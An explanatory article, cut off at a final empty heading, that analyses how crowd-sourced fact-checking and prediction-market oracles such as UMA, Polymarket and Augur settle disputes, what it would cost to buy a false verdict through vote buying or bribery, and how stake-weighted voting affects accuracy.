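# Manipulation of crowd-sourced fact-checking with financial stakes

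## How fact-checking with money at stake works

Crowd-sourced fact-checking collects answers from many people, mostly strangers to one another, and combines them into a verdict on whether a claim is true. Some systems also require participants to risk a stake, which may be a bet on the answer, a deposit they lose if their claim is wrong, or digital tokens that they vote with and the system can take away. Betting sites rely on such systems to decide which customers to pay, and some projects apply the same idea to news and online content. A rich participant, or a group acting together, may want a false answer and have the money to try to buy it.

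Weighting votes by stake removes the advantage of opening many accounts. If a site gives every account one vote and accounts cost almost nothing, an attacker can open a thousand of them and outvote everyone else. When one actor pretends to be many like this, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, counters such attacks without money, by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Other systems weight each vote by the voter's stake, which is called token-weighted voting. One of them is UMA, a blockchain project whose token holders settle disputed bets. According to UMA's *FAQs*, a voter needs no minimum holding, and influence is proportional to the number of tokens staked. A person who stakes 10,000 tokens therefore has the same weight with one account as with a hundred.

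When votes are weighted by tokens, opening more accounts adds no voting power, but spending more money on tokens can add a great deal. A large holder, whom traders call a "whale", has enough money or tokens to move a price or a vote alone. When a few whales own most of the voting tokens, they control the verdicts (plutocratic capture). Token weighting also doesn't show how many people are behind a vote. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, a reconstruction of the records of the betting site Polymarket, Nechepurenko (2026) does not treat a blockchain address as an owner, because the address identifies only the account that carried out a transaction.

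### Betting, bonding and voting

People on a prediction market stake money on their beliefs by trading contracts about future events. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes a common form, in which a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the price is 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has an even chance expects to gain 20 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 10% sells. Traders often read the resulting price as a probability, though it is only an estimate and can change with the next trade.

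A bond is a deposit that someone posts with a claim or a challenge and loses if that claim or challenge fails. The system accepts a bonded claim as true unless somebody risks money to contest it. The risk of losing the deposit discourages careless claims, and the system saves labour because only disputed claims have to be judged. But a false claim becomes the verdict if nobody notices it.

In a voting system, token holders decide the answer, and they gain or lose according to how the others voted. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) groups UMA with Augur and Astraea as designs in which the vote is final. In Augur, a challenge can escalate to token holders who commit stake to competing answers. Astraea puts a true-or-false proposition directly to its voters.

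In a prediction market, somebody has to establish which bets won. The final decision on which side to pay is called the settlement, and the procedure that supplies a market or a computer program with the facts is called its oracle. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for event contracts, settles its own markets. Kota explains that its operations team checks official sources and a committee decides ambiguous cases. Polymarket relies mostly on bonds and votes.

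### UMA's procedure on Polymarket

Every Polymarket bet has a title and written rules, and it settles according to the rules rather than the title. In the rules, Polymarket names the source that will decide the question, sets the end date and explains how edge cases will be treated. The rules go to UMA as a request for an answer, along with the reward for a correct answer, the size of the bond and a minimum period for challenges. Bets on short-term price movements settle from an automatic data feed and never reach UMA.

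Question rules can also be expanded after trading has begun. Polymarket may publish "additional context", though it promises not to change the basic intent of the question. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by question creators in a record of 185,550 questions. In 83% of 1,711 matches between a clarification and a particular request, the clarification came after the request was created but before anyone had proposed an answer.

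Once the outcome is known, a proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. The proposer gets the bond back and collects the reward if the answer is accepted, but loses the bond if the answer is wrong or submitted too early.

Polymarket tells its users that anyone can propose, while UMA describes a list of approved addresses. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Polymarket chooses which markets use the list and newcomers can build a record on the others. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires an address to have at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, manages the list and keeps discretion over it. By November 2025 the list held 177 addresses. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month after enforcement began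 in September 2025. Because this compares periods before and after enforcement, a change in the mix of questions could account for some of the drop.

A challenge period follows, lasting two hours by default, though a routine sports result can pass after as little as 15 minutes. Risk Labs also automatically reviews proposals, and if the review flags one, the period stays open until the Risk Labs team closes it. If nobody objects in time, the answer is final.

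Nearly all bets are settled by one person's answer that nobody contests. UMA reports that 99.8% of requests never need a vote. Nechepurenko's Polymarket record contains 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%, and Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied concerned proposals made too early. The accuracy of an uncontested answer depends on someone checking it and being willing to put up money to dispute it within a couple of hours.

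To dispute a proposal, a challenger posts a bond equal to the proposer's. The first dispute opens a new request with the same rules, and the bet follows that request, so that one person's mistake does not delay payment for days. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the newest contract linking UMA to Polymarket, describes the same arrangement, in which token holders still vote on the first disputed request but their answer does not affect the bet. Only a second dispute leads to a binding vote. At the typical rate, challengers must risk two bonds, totaling $1,500, to force a binding vote. A challenger who proves right recovers the bond and receives half of the proposer's.

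Polymarket allows 24 to 48 hours for debate in UMA's Discord channels. A vote follows, which UMA calls the Data Verification Mechanism. Voters have 24 hours to submit a hashed vote, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes their choice without disclosing it, and then another 24 hours to reveal that choice. They can answer yes, no, a 50–50 split, or "too early", which keeps the market open and starts another request. Polymarket expects a disputed settlement to take four to six days in total.

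An answer wins when voters holding 65% of all staked tokens back it and at least 5 million tokens are used to vote. If a vote falls short of either requirement, it rolls into the next round, and under the settings described in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, voters can let a request lapse after four rolls. UMA previously accepted a simple majority; the proposal to raise the threshold appeared on its forum in April 2025. The higher threshold makes a false verdict harder to force, but it also lets holders of slightly more than 35% of the stake block any verdict, including a true one.

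Money then changes hands among the voters. Anyone who backed a losing answer, or failed to vote, loses 0.1% of their stake. This is slashing. The winners divide the proceeds in proportion to their own stakes:

reward = total slashed × voter's stake ÷ stake of all correct voters

Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens. Those with 14 million vote for the winning answer, and those with the other 6 million vote for something else or don't vote. Slashing takes 6,000 tokens from the second group and gives them to the first. A winner with 10,000 tokens staked receives about 4.3 tokens, while a loser with the same stake loses 10. Every staker also earns newly issued tokens, recently about 17% a year, regardless of how they vote. UMA originally set the penalty so that someone who missed every vote would roughly break even over the year.

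Operators and administrators can also affect how a question is settled. OpenZeppelin's review assumes that the operators who open requests, set bonds and trigger the final settlement act in good faith. Nechepurenko found functions in Polymarket's code that let administrators pause, reset or manually resolve a question, but notes that their presence does not prove anyone has used them.

### Why voters might tell the truth

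UMA has no answer key to check votes against, and it pays voters for agreeing with the majority, whatever the majority chose. The argument that they will vote honestly is therefore about coordination. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often manage to pick the same meeting place because one option, called a Schelling point, stands out to all of them. UMA voters similarly have to guess what a crowd of strangers will answer, and the truth is the answer that each of them can find alone by reading the rules and the news. If a team lost the match, for example, "it lost" is the easiest answer to expect from everyone else. Hiding the votes supports this argument, because lazy voters have nobody to copy.

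The main condition for this reasoning is that voters don't collude. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* includes it, describing truth as the most likely consensus of "non-colluding participants". In game theory, honest voting is an equilibrium because a voter who expects everyone else to be honest does best by being honest too. Universal lying is an equilibrium for the same reason. A voter who expects 70% of the stake to back a false "yes" would lose 0.1% of her tokens by voting "no", without changing the verdict.

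In coordinated voting, several participants agree, or are paid, to vote the same way regardless of the facts. The secrecy that UMA presents as a defence offers only partial protection. Participants can still make a deal before voting, and when the votes are revealed on the second day, a buyer can check that the sellers voted as agreed.

Even when voters have made no deal, the true answer may not be the obvious one to vote for. If the rules are ambiguous, voters have to guess how others will read them. Hard questions also take more work to answer, and Liu and colleagues point out that UMA's penalty for a missed vote doesn't depend on how much work a question takes. Following the prevailing opinion on Discord takes less effort than checking the evidence, but UMA's *Voter Guide* warns that some commenters there may be trying to sway the vote for their own profit. Voters may also have bets of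 their own, and even a modest bet can matter more to them than a penalty of 10 tokens on a stake of 10,000.

UMA concedes that slashing is a small deterrent and relies more on the value of the token itself. Stakers must wait a week to withdraw. The project argues that if they forced a false verdict, confidence in UMA would collapse and their tokens would lose much of their value before they could sell. A contributor to *A not-quite-cryptoeconomic decentralized oracle*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, classes UMA as a "Schellingcoin" design because the market value of the entire token backs each answer. Liu and colleagues object that the loss bears no fixed relation to what an attacker could win on a given bet, and that none of it goes to the bettors who lost out. UMA's own FAQs also overstate the obstacle in places by saying that an attacker would need 65% of all UMA tokens. The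 rule counts only staked tokens, so an attacker needs fewer whenever some holders leave theirs unstaked.

### Price, verdict and evidence

Someone who wants a false answer can interfere at several points. Suppose people are betting on whether a ministry will publish a report by 30 June, with the ministry's website as the deciding source, and no report is coming.

An attacker could move the price by buying "yes" contracts in bulk in early June. She might lift it from 10 cents to 40, and anyone who reads the price as a probability would then think publication fairly likely. But her purchases don't change how the market settles. The contracts will be worthless on 30 June, so she will lose her money unless she can sell them before then. Meanwhile, traders who know the price is too high can profit by selling to her, which pushes it back down.

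To buy the verdict, an attacker targets the settlement instead of the price. Liu and colleagues describe how this could be profitable, since contracts on the losing side trade near zero once the true outcome is clear. In July the attacker might buy 100,000 "yes" contracts at 2 cents each, for $2,000. If she can then get a false "yes" through UMA's vote, by owning tokens or paying those who do, the contracts pay $100,000. Other traders could correct a distorted price by selling, but they cannot undo a false settlement that way, and no independent body reviews the vote. Whether the attack is worth attempting depends on how the winnings compare with the cost of controlling the vote.

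She could also change the evidence instead of targeting traders or voters, for instance by hacking the website to show a report or by bribing an official to publish one. Voters who follow the rules would then answer "yes" in good faith. Bonds and slashing offer no protection, because the voters have reported the named source correctly. A voter who knew about the hack and answered "no" would lose tokens. Nechepurenko similarly distinguishes between market-price, outcome and resolution manipulation, where outcome manipulation means interfering with the event itself. Tampering with the event and tampering with its record can be grouped together here, because in both cases an honest vote produces the answer the attacker wanted.

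Each attack faces a different defence, so a market whose prices recover quickly from a large trade may still have a vote that is cheap to buy. But one attack can help another. UMA's guide advises voters on prediction markets to look at the market odds, so a trader who pushes up the price before a vote also changes one of the clues voters use to guess how others will vote.

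## Theory: the cost of buying a false verdict

Buying a verdict is profitable only if the attacker earns more from the false answer (the gain from corruption) than she loses by forcing it (the cost of corruption). A staked vote is therefore safe against attackers who care only about money when the cost is at least as large as the gain.

Liu and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule for how much stake a bet needs. Suppose voters commit stake worth W to a question, an answer needs a share α of that stake to win, and a false verdict could earn an attacker at most π. She has to put at least αW behind the false answer. If the system then takes all of it away, the attack cannot make a profit as long as

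αW ≥ π, which is the same as W ≥ π ÷ α

The estimate of π is the market's open interest, the total value of bets still awaiting settlement, because a false verdict cannot pay out more than the market holds. For a market with open interest of $13 million and UMA's threshold of 65%, voters must commit $13 million ÷ 0.65, or $20 million. An attacker would then have to risk $13 million of stake to force a verdict worth at most $13 million to her. At a threshold of 50%, voters would have to commit $26 million.

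An attacker who buys $13 million of tokens still owns them after the vote and can sell them, so the purchase costs her little unless something destroys their value. The rule assumes that slashing will.

### When the vote is final

UMA slashes voters on the losing side, meaning it takes some of their staked tokens, so honest voters lose tokens when a false answer wins. Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens worth $1 each, and an attacker votes 13 million of them for a false "yes". The holders who voted "no" with the other 7 million lose 0.1% of them, or 7,000 tokens. The attacker collects those tokens and loses none of her $13 million stake to slashing.

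She can still lose money if the token's price falls. UMA's rules don't set the size of the fall, but a 30% drop, for illustration, would reduce the value of her $13 million of tokens by $3.9 million. If she held every winning bet, she would collect $13 million and end up about $9.1 million ahead, minus whatever she paid for the bets.

If the token loses a fraction d of its value, the attack is therefore unprofitable only when dαW ≥ π. If the token falls 30%, the $13 million market needs about $67 million of stake instead of $20 million. With only $20 million staked, the attacker profits unless the token becomes worthless, in which case she breaks even. She could also reduce her loss by betting in advance that the token's price will fall.

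### Forks and the collapse of the token

UMA relies on a collapse in its token's price to punish a false verdict, whereas Augur's voting procedure includes its own punishment. *Augur* (2015), the project's white paper, describes a last resort called a fork, which splits the voting token, REP, according to the answer each holder supports.

People who contest an answer post REP deposits, which grow from round to round. A fork begins when a single deposit reaches 2.5% of all REP, or 275,000 of the 11 million tokens in existence. Augur then creates a separate copy of itself, called a universe, for each possible answer. Holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one universe, and they can never move them back. The universe that receives the most tokens settles the disputed bet. All other unsettled bets can move only to that universe, so an attacker who wins a fork could also decide those.

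The developers also expect REP in the false universe to lose its value, even if that universe attracts the most tokens. They reason that traders will not want to bet where voters have lied, and that without traders the tokens there earn no fees. Honest holders keep their REP in the true universe, whereas a fall in UMA's price hurts honest and dishonest holders alike.

The cost of an attack follows from the number of tokens the attacker has to sacrifice. She must move more REP to the false universe than honest holders move to the true one. If M tokens exist, a share S of them reaches the true universe, and a token worth P before the fork is worth only F in the false universe, she loses at least

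(P − F) × S × M

Augur's developers set F at zero and S at one half. They assume that bets on other sites that copy Augur's verdicts add no more than 50% to Augur's own open interest. The attacker's largest gain is then 1.5 times Augur's open interest, and her loss is half the value of all REP, so REP must be worth at least three times the open interest, or $39 million for open interest of $13 million. To leave a margin, the developers aim for five times, or $65 million. Once a week the system adjusts the fee that bettors pay, between 0.01% and 33.3%, to move the value of REP towards the target.

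These multiples depend on guesses about how people will behave. An earlier version of *Augur* assumed that only 20% of tokens would reach the true universe, which raises the minimum from three times open interest to seven and a half times. *Augur* acknowledges that nobody can count the outside bets. A big sporting event can also increase open interest too quickly for weekly fee changes to keep up.

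The expected collapse also requires people to agree on which universe is false. In 2006 the betting exchange TradeSports took bets on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. North Korea did so on 5 July, as was widely reported. TradeSports ruled that the conditions had not been met, because the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which had not given it. Augur's developers use the case to show how a fork could leave REP with some value in more than one universe. An attacker who chose a debatable question would then keep part of her money.

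A fork can copy voting tokens but not the dollars that bettors have deposited. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Vitalik Buterin, 2015) proposed forks for this kind of voting, on the condition that the voting system controls nothing of value that belongs to the layer beneath it, because only then can each copy run on its own. A bet paid in dollars breaks this condition, since somebody has to choose which copy gets the money. Augur gives the money to the copy with the most tokens, so an attacker who wins the fork may lose her REP and still collect the bets.

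A token may have little value left to lose, as REP's price shows. The Defiant, a blockchain finance news site, reported that REP had fallen more than 99% from a peak above $340. At $3.40, all 11 million tokens would be worth about $37 million. They could protect about $12.5 million of open interest under Augur's minimum rule, or about $7.5 million under its target of five times open interest.

Augur's developers have since proposed a redesign called Lituus. According to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*, it would issue new REP after a fork and auction it, so an attacker would have to buy a dominant holding twice. The project estimates that an attack would cost about 134% of the value of all REP, up from about 92%. Because both figures are proportions of REP's total value, an attack would still cost little if that value were low.

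Augur has also tested its existing fork mechanism live. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated article favourable to the project, describes a "Moon Fork" that grew out of a market on NASA's Artemis II mission and gave holders two months to move their tokens. The developers had planned to create a market for the test and take it through 12 to 20 weeks of disputes. The test can show whether holders notice a fork and pick the right universe, but it is a weak test of the economic argument unless somebody stands to win a large sum from the wrong one.

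Even a severe collapse may deter less than its total cost suggests, because the people who decide the vote bear only part of it. Newman makes this argument in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* about miners, who maintain blockchains such as Bitcoin by contributing computing power. An attacker can arrange the bribes so that each small miner's decision barely changes the attack's chance of success, and most of the damage falls on other people.

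The same reasoning applies to token holders. If a successful attack cuts the token price by 30%, a voter with 10,000 tokens worth $1 each loses $3,000 whether or not she took part. If her vote has a one in a hundred chance of deciding the outcome, joining the attack adds only $30 to her expected loss. A holder of several million tokens would want a much larger bribe, since her vote may well be decisive, but she also needs fewer partners to mount an attack for her own profit.

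### Bribery by conditional promise

A briber may not have to pay anything. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes Andrew Miller's scheme for attacking votes in which each voter receives a reward, P, for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. If the true answer is "no" and the attacker wants "yes", she promises to pay P plus a small extra amount, ε (epsilon), to everyone who votes "yes", but only if "no" wins.

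With a reward of $10 and an extra $1, a voter faces these payoffs:

| What most others vote | She votes "no" (true) | She votes "yes" (false), without the promise | She votes "yes" (false), with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| "Yes" | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Without the briber's promise, a voter does best by voting with the majority. With it, she does better by voting "yes", whichever answer she expects to win. If "no" wins, the briber pays her $11 for her "yes" vote, more than the usual $10 she would have earned by voting "no". If "yes" wins, she earns the usual $10 for voting with the majority. When everybody reasons this way, "yes" wins and the briber owes nothing. Voters don't need to believe the attack will succeed, because the briber has promised to pay them if it fails.

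The voters do have to believe that the attacker would pay. She can rely on her reputation or a trusted middleman, or lock the money in a computer program that pays automatically. Soóki-Tóth et al. (2025) study blockchains on which such bribery contracts are cheap and require no trust between the parties, because the contract can often check automatically whether someone did what the briber asked. A contract could get that information from UMA's public reveal of the votes. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes that reward obedience from bribes that pay only when the attack succeeds. Miller's bribe is unusual because it pays only when the attack fails.

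UMA's penalties are so small that the promised bribe could be small too. In the earlier example of a UMA vote, a holder of 10,000 tokens gained about 4.3 tokens by winning and lost 10 by losing. A promise of slightly more than 14.3 tokens would make up for being on the losing side. Even if a briber paid that amount for every 10,000 tokens whatever the result, she would spend about 18,600 tokens to bribe the holders of 13 million. At $1 each, that is about $18,600, a trivial sum next to a $13 million market. The figure applies only to voters who consider only UMA's rewards and penalties, and not their conscience or the future price of their tokens.

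The payoff table also leaves out close votes. Suppose there are 99 voters and 98 of them split evenly. The last voter then decides the majority and earns $10 either way. An outcome of 50 "no" votes and 49 "yes" votes is therefore stable, because a truthful voter who switched would make "yes" win and cancel the bribe, so she would gain nothing. The true verdict wins, and the briber has to pay $11 to each of the 49 "yes" voters, or $539 in total. But the voters would need to agree beforehand on who tells the truth and who takes the larger payment.

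Buterin considers a version of this defence in which each person votes randomly, with a 60% chance of choosing the truth. The voters would usually reach the right verdict and collect some of the attacker's money as well. But anyone who finds the bribe worth taking 40% of the time does better by taking it every time, and as voters switch to doing so, the truthful majority disappears.

Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, trace early versions of Augur to Truthcoin, a voting system they date to 2014. Its designer, Paul Sztorc, proposed penalties that grow with disagreement. Under his rule, voters post large deposits, and the minority in an almost even vote loses its entire deposits. The briber must then promise each voter more than the whole deposit. Her trick still works, and still costs nothing if it succeeds, but she has to convince voters that she could pay an enormous sum if it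 failed.

Another proposal lets the next round of voting decide who earned a reward in the current one. An attacker then has to corrupt every later round too, or voters will expect a future majority to punish them. Buterin finds two weaknesses in this defense. If voters foresee that the attacker will pay everyone in some distant round, they have a reason to cooperate with her in every round before it. People also value distant rewards less than immediate ones, which limits how much she must put up.

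Buterin's preferred solution combines a fork with a bet against the verdict. After the vote, anyone can deposit 50 times the ordinary reward to declare that the majority was wrong. The system then splits into two copies, and users choose which copy to rely on. With a reward of $10, a challenger gains $550 if the majority was false and users abandon its copy, but loses $600 if the majority was true. A voter therefore profits most by challenging the verdict if they expect others to lie, and otherwise by voting for the truth. Buterin concludes that nobody would vote for the false answer, provided that users recognise the truth and follow it, which Augur's fork also requires.

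People who would lose from a false verdict could also promise bribes. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, discusses bribers who bid against each other. In a $13 million market, the holders of the true side could lose up to $13 million, so they could afford to outbid an attacker. But they may be thousands of strangers, each of whom would prefer that someone else pay.

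Buterin observes that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, so he does not treat Miller's argument as a forecast. He suggests that mining may have survived because enough participants act honestly to leave an attacker unsure of success. An unsure attacker must consider that she may have to pay what she promised.

### Review after the vote

Liu and colleagues add a reviewer from outside the vote. They start from a 2025 bet on a Ukrainian minerals deal, which UMA's voters settled as "yes" before any agreement existed, with no later check on the result. In their design, token holders still decide disputed bets, and the market pays out as soon as the result is certain. But the stake behind the winning answer stays locked afterwards, for 48 hours in their calculations. During that time, anyone who believes the verdict is false can post a bond and appeal to the trusted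 reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the system slashes the stake of everyone who voted for the false answer and uses it to compensate the bettors who lost out.

The review does not reverse the payout, so an attacker keeps her winnings. The slashed stake must therefore be worth at least as much as the gain. The advantage is that ordinary bettors can use their money without waiting for the review, and the reviewer only sees cases that somebody has paid to appeal.

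Miller's promise no longer works when the reviewer is reliable. A voter who helps a false "yes" win loses her stake, and the briber owes her nothing because the bribe is due only if "yes" fails. To recruit her, the briber would have to compensate her for the lost stake. Buying the votes behind $13 million of stake would then cost roughly $13 million, as the original inequality requires.

That inequality includes only the stake that voters commit to the question, and checking a difficult bet takes time. Liu and colleagues therefore have the system announce a fixed reward pool for each bet before voters decide whether to take part. Participants share the pool in proportion to their stakes. Liu and colleagues compare this with paying a set rate per dollar of stake, using a bet that needs only $10 of backing. One voter has $100 and would put 90 cents' worth of effort into checking the bet, while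 another has $1,000 and would put in $5' worth. The lowest rate that attracts either of them is half a cent per dollar, which brings in the voter with $1,000 and costs $5. A pool of $1 instead attracts the voter with $100, whose stake is more than enough.

The paper proves that finding the cheapest pool exactly can be computationally intractable, even for a single bet. It instead uses a shortcut that ranks voters by the cost of checking per dollar of stake and adds each one who would still make a profit. No participant can then do better by changing only her own choice, though a cheaper pool might exist.

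### One stake behind several bets

UMA holders use the same staked tokens to vote on every question in a round. Liu and colleagues grouped their Polymarket cases by voting round and kept 401, of which 324 included more than one disputed bet. An attacker who controls a round can therefore corrupt several bets while risking her stake only once.

Suppose the same $20 million of stake backs two markets, each with open interest of $13 million. Each market satisfies the rule on its own, but a group with $13 million of the stake could force false verdicts in both. The group could gain up to $26 million, twice as much as from one market, and would lose the same $13 million to slashing.

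Liu and colleagues prevent this with two conditions that the system checks before it lets a set of bets go to a vote. Every bet must have enough stake behind it, by the rule π ÷ α. The system also divides each bet's required stake among its voters in proportion to what they committed, and adds up each voter's portions across all the bets. No voter's total may exceed the stake she really has. In symbols, if bet j requires stake rⱼ and has attracted Wⱼ, and voter i has committed wᵢⱼ to it out of a total stake σᵢ, the conditions are

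Wⱼ ≥ rⱼ for every bet, and Σⱼ rⱼ × wᵢⱼ ÷ Wⱼ ≤ σᵢ for every voter

In the example, a voter with $1 million has committed the full amount to each of the two markets. She holds one twentieth of the stake in each, so her portion of each $20 million requirement is $1 million. She would need $2 million in total, so the system would postpone one of the bets. If voters as a group had committed $40 million to each market, her portion of each requirement would be $500,000, and her $1 million would just cover both.

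When both conditions hold, no group of voters can gain more from false verdicts than it loses in stake, however it spreads its votes over the bets. The proof divides the winnings from each corrupted bet among the attackers according to the stake each one used. Because every bet has enough backing, a dollar of attacking stake never accounts for more than a dollar of winnings on that bet. The limit on each voter's total keeps her share of the winnings across all bets from exceeding the stake she can lose. Adding up the voters gives the result for the group.

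But reusing stake doesn't create extra protection. Liu and colleagues show that a set of bets can pass only if their requirements add up to no more than the value of all available stake, the same limit that would apply if voters had to divide their tokens between bets. UMA's procedure has no such limit and puts every disputed question to the vote, however much money is at risk in total.

### A simulation with Polymarket's disputes

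Liu and colleagues applied the rule to 3,029 Polymarket markets that someone had challenged before June 2026. They took each market's open interest at the time of the challenge, set the threshold at 65%, and valued UMA voters' staked tokens at the prices of the day.

In 24 of the markets (0.8%), the required stake was larger than all the UMA stake available. The possible gain from a false verdict in those markets exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. Even a small share matters because an attacker can choose her target and would look for such a market. The other 3,005 markets were not safe under UMA's existing rules either. They had enough stake behind them to deter an attack if a false majority stood to lose its stake, but those rules do not impose that loss.

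The available protection also changes with the token's price. In the paper's test of a hypothetical market with $5 million in open interest, some of UMA's historical stakes were too small to support the market, so they must have been worth less than about $7.7 million. The paper attributes the shortage to a decline in the stake's dollar value after 2025.

Attracting voters, by contrast, looks cheap. UMA's records don't show what it costs a voter to check a bet, so the paper assumes average costs of 20 cents for a check with help from AI, $1 for about five minutes of human work and $4 for about 20 minutes, and simulates each market 1,000 times at each cost. The table gives the reward that would be enough for 99% of the markets that passed, and the reward that would be enough for 99% of voting rounds when the system has to secure all the bets in a round together.

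| Average cost of checking, per voter | Reward for a single bet | Reward for a whole round |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | About $20 | About $200 |
| $1 | About $120 | About $1,000 |
| $4 | About $480 | About $4,000 |

The figures for whole rounds come from a more cautious method, in which enough large voters are selected to cover every bet and each is paid enough to be willing to check all the bets. Even at the highest cost, 95% of rounds needed less than $500. One forfeited $750 UMA bond would cover the reward for nearly any individual bet.

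The cost is low partly because the system can often secure a bet by recruiting one or a few large voters. But this leaves the verdict to very few people, whose honesty depends on the prospect of losing their stake, and therefore on the reviewer.

The security proof assumes that somebody appeals every false verdict in time and that the reviewer always judges correctly. Liu and colleagues do not work out who the reviewer would be or what it would cost to corrupt one. If an attacker could bribe the reviewer for $1 million, the $20 million of stake behind the vote would offer little protection. The reviewer also needs a right answer to judge by, so the model covers only bets with a clear outcome. They accept that slashing people for an incorrect vote has no clear meaning when the rules allow more than one reading, and recommend better wording before trading starts. They also assume that everyone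 who votes has checked the evidence, so the model leaves out voters who copy the popular answer to collect the reward.

Open interest is an uncertain measure of what an attacker could gain. It is too high when she owns only some of the bets on the false side, as she usually would, and too low when people have bet on the same question elsewhere or bet more money after the challenge. It also leaves out reasons for wanting a false verdict that are unrelated to betting. Buterin warned in 2015 that nobody can measure all the outside ways to profit from an attack. For instance, a company might pay far more to have a damaging claim about it declared false than anyone had bet on the answer.

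## Theory: whether stake-weighted votes are more accurate

Even without an attacker, voters can reach a false verdict if too many of them make the same mistake. Supporters of token-weighted voting expect it to reduce such mistakes, since people with more money at stake have more reason to check the facts. But the weighting can give a few people most of the votes, so the verdict depends mainly on their opinions.

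### What a concentrated vote loses

The case for combining many opinions goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has a right answer, that voters judge independently, and that each has the same chance, above 50%, of finding the answer. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100% as more people vote (Strnad 2025, *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*).

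The table applies this to voters who are each right 60% of the time.

| How the votes are divided | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 101 voters with one vote each | 98% |
| 9 voters with one vote each | 73% |
| One voter with 20 votes, 81 voters with one each | 73% |
| One voter with 40 votes, 61 voters with one each | 60% |
| One voter with more than half of the votes | 60% |

A large holder can make the other voters nearly irrelevant without holding a majority. If someone with 40 votes is wrong, 51 of the other 61 voters have to be right to outvote her, and on average only about 37 are. If she has 20 votes, a crowd of 82 people, including her, is still only as accurate as nine people with one vote each. Rahman and colleagues report that five wallets control 45.6% of UMA's votes.

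Under UMA's 65% threshold, the 101 equal voters would give the true answer enough votes to pass only about 16% of the time, and a false answer almost never. Otherwise the question would go to another round. On hard questions, the threshold therefore protects an honest crowd from false verdicts mainly because the crowd usually reaches no verdict.

The theorem also requires voters to make their mistakes independently, which *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) calls arguably its most consequential assumption in practice. Strnad imagines 3,000 voters who are each right 52.5% of the time. Their majority is right 99.7% of the time if they judge independently, but only 52.5% of the time if they all copy the same Discord post, because they are then in effect one voter. The copying voters would also outvote a better-informed person who is right 73% of the time.

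Weaker connections between voters reduce accuracy less. In the model of *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), a majority of voters who influence one another is still right more often than any one of them, but its accuracy levels off below 100% however many people vote. When voters are wrong more often than right, as they might be about a misleadingly worded question, the majority is wrong more often than a single voter, and adding voters makes a false verdict more likely.

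### Tsoukalas and Falk's model

Tsoukalas and Falk (2020), in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, ask how token weighting affects people who estimate something on a scale, such as the quality of a news source. Everyone starts with the same expectation and then receives a private estimate, which equals the true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent, and some people's tend to be smaller than others'. Each person submits a number, and the system averages the numbers by token holdings:

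result = τ₁v₁ + τ₂v₂ + … + τₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is a person's vote and τᵢ is her share of all tokens. The tokens become more valuable as the result gets closer to the truth, so every voter wants an accurate result. Nobody has bet on the answer, and the system doesn't reward anyone for agreeing with the majority. The voters know how many tokens the others hold and how reliable their information is.

The model compares truthful and strategic voting. A truthful voter submits her best estimate, which combines the starting expectation with her private evidence. A strategic voter submits whatever number will make the final average most accurate, even if it differs from her best estimate.

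Suppose two people expect the quality to be 1, and each then receives a private estimate of 4 that is as reliable as the starting expectation. Each would conclude that the quality is 2.5, halfway between the two. Someone who saw both private estimates would average 1, 4 and 4 to get 3. If both people vote truthfully, any weighted average of their votes is 2.5. This is too low because each vote already includes the starting expectation, which therefore gets half the weight in the average instead of a third.

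Strategic voters correct for this. If one holds 20% of the tokens and the other 80%, they vote 6 and 2.25, and the weighted average is exactly 3. The small holder exaggerates because the system gives her evidence too little weight. Tsoukalas and Falk prove that when everyone votes strategically, the result is as accurate as the combined evidence allows, whether the system weights votes by tokens or equally. Under token weighting, a single truthful voter makes the result less accurate than that, and accuracy falls further as more people vote truthfully.

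When truthful voters are equally well informed, equal weighting is always at least as accurate as token weighting, and its advantage grows as holdings become more unequal. In the two-person example with truthful voters, equal weighting reduces the average squared error to 37.5% of its value before the vote, while weighting by an 80–20 split of tokens reduces it to 42%. The best possible use of the evidence would reduce it to 33.3%.

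Token weighting can be more accurate than equal weighting if some voters know more than others. Tsoukalas and Falk consider two truthful voters, one of whom typically makes errors two-thirds the size of the other's. Token weighting beats equal weighting only when the better-informed voter holds between half and about 90% of the tokens. Above that, the other voter's evidence gets too little weight. Averaged over all possible divisions of the tokens, equal weighting comes about a third closer than token weighting to the best possible accuracy.

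That average treats every division of tokens as equally likely, which assumes that wealth and knowledge are unrelated. It therefore isn't evidence against a system in which better-informed voters reliably hold more tokens. The reassuring result about strategic voters doesn't carry over to UMA. Tsoukalas and Falk note that their model is less suited to yes-or-no decisions, and a voter who can only answer "yes" or "no" can't make up for a small holding by exaggerating.

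### When stake tracks knowledge

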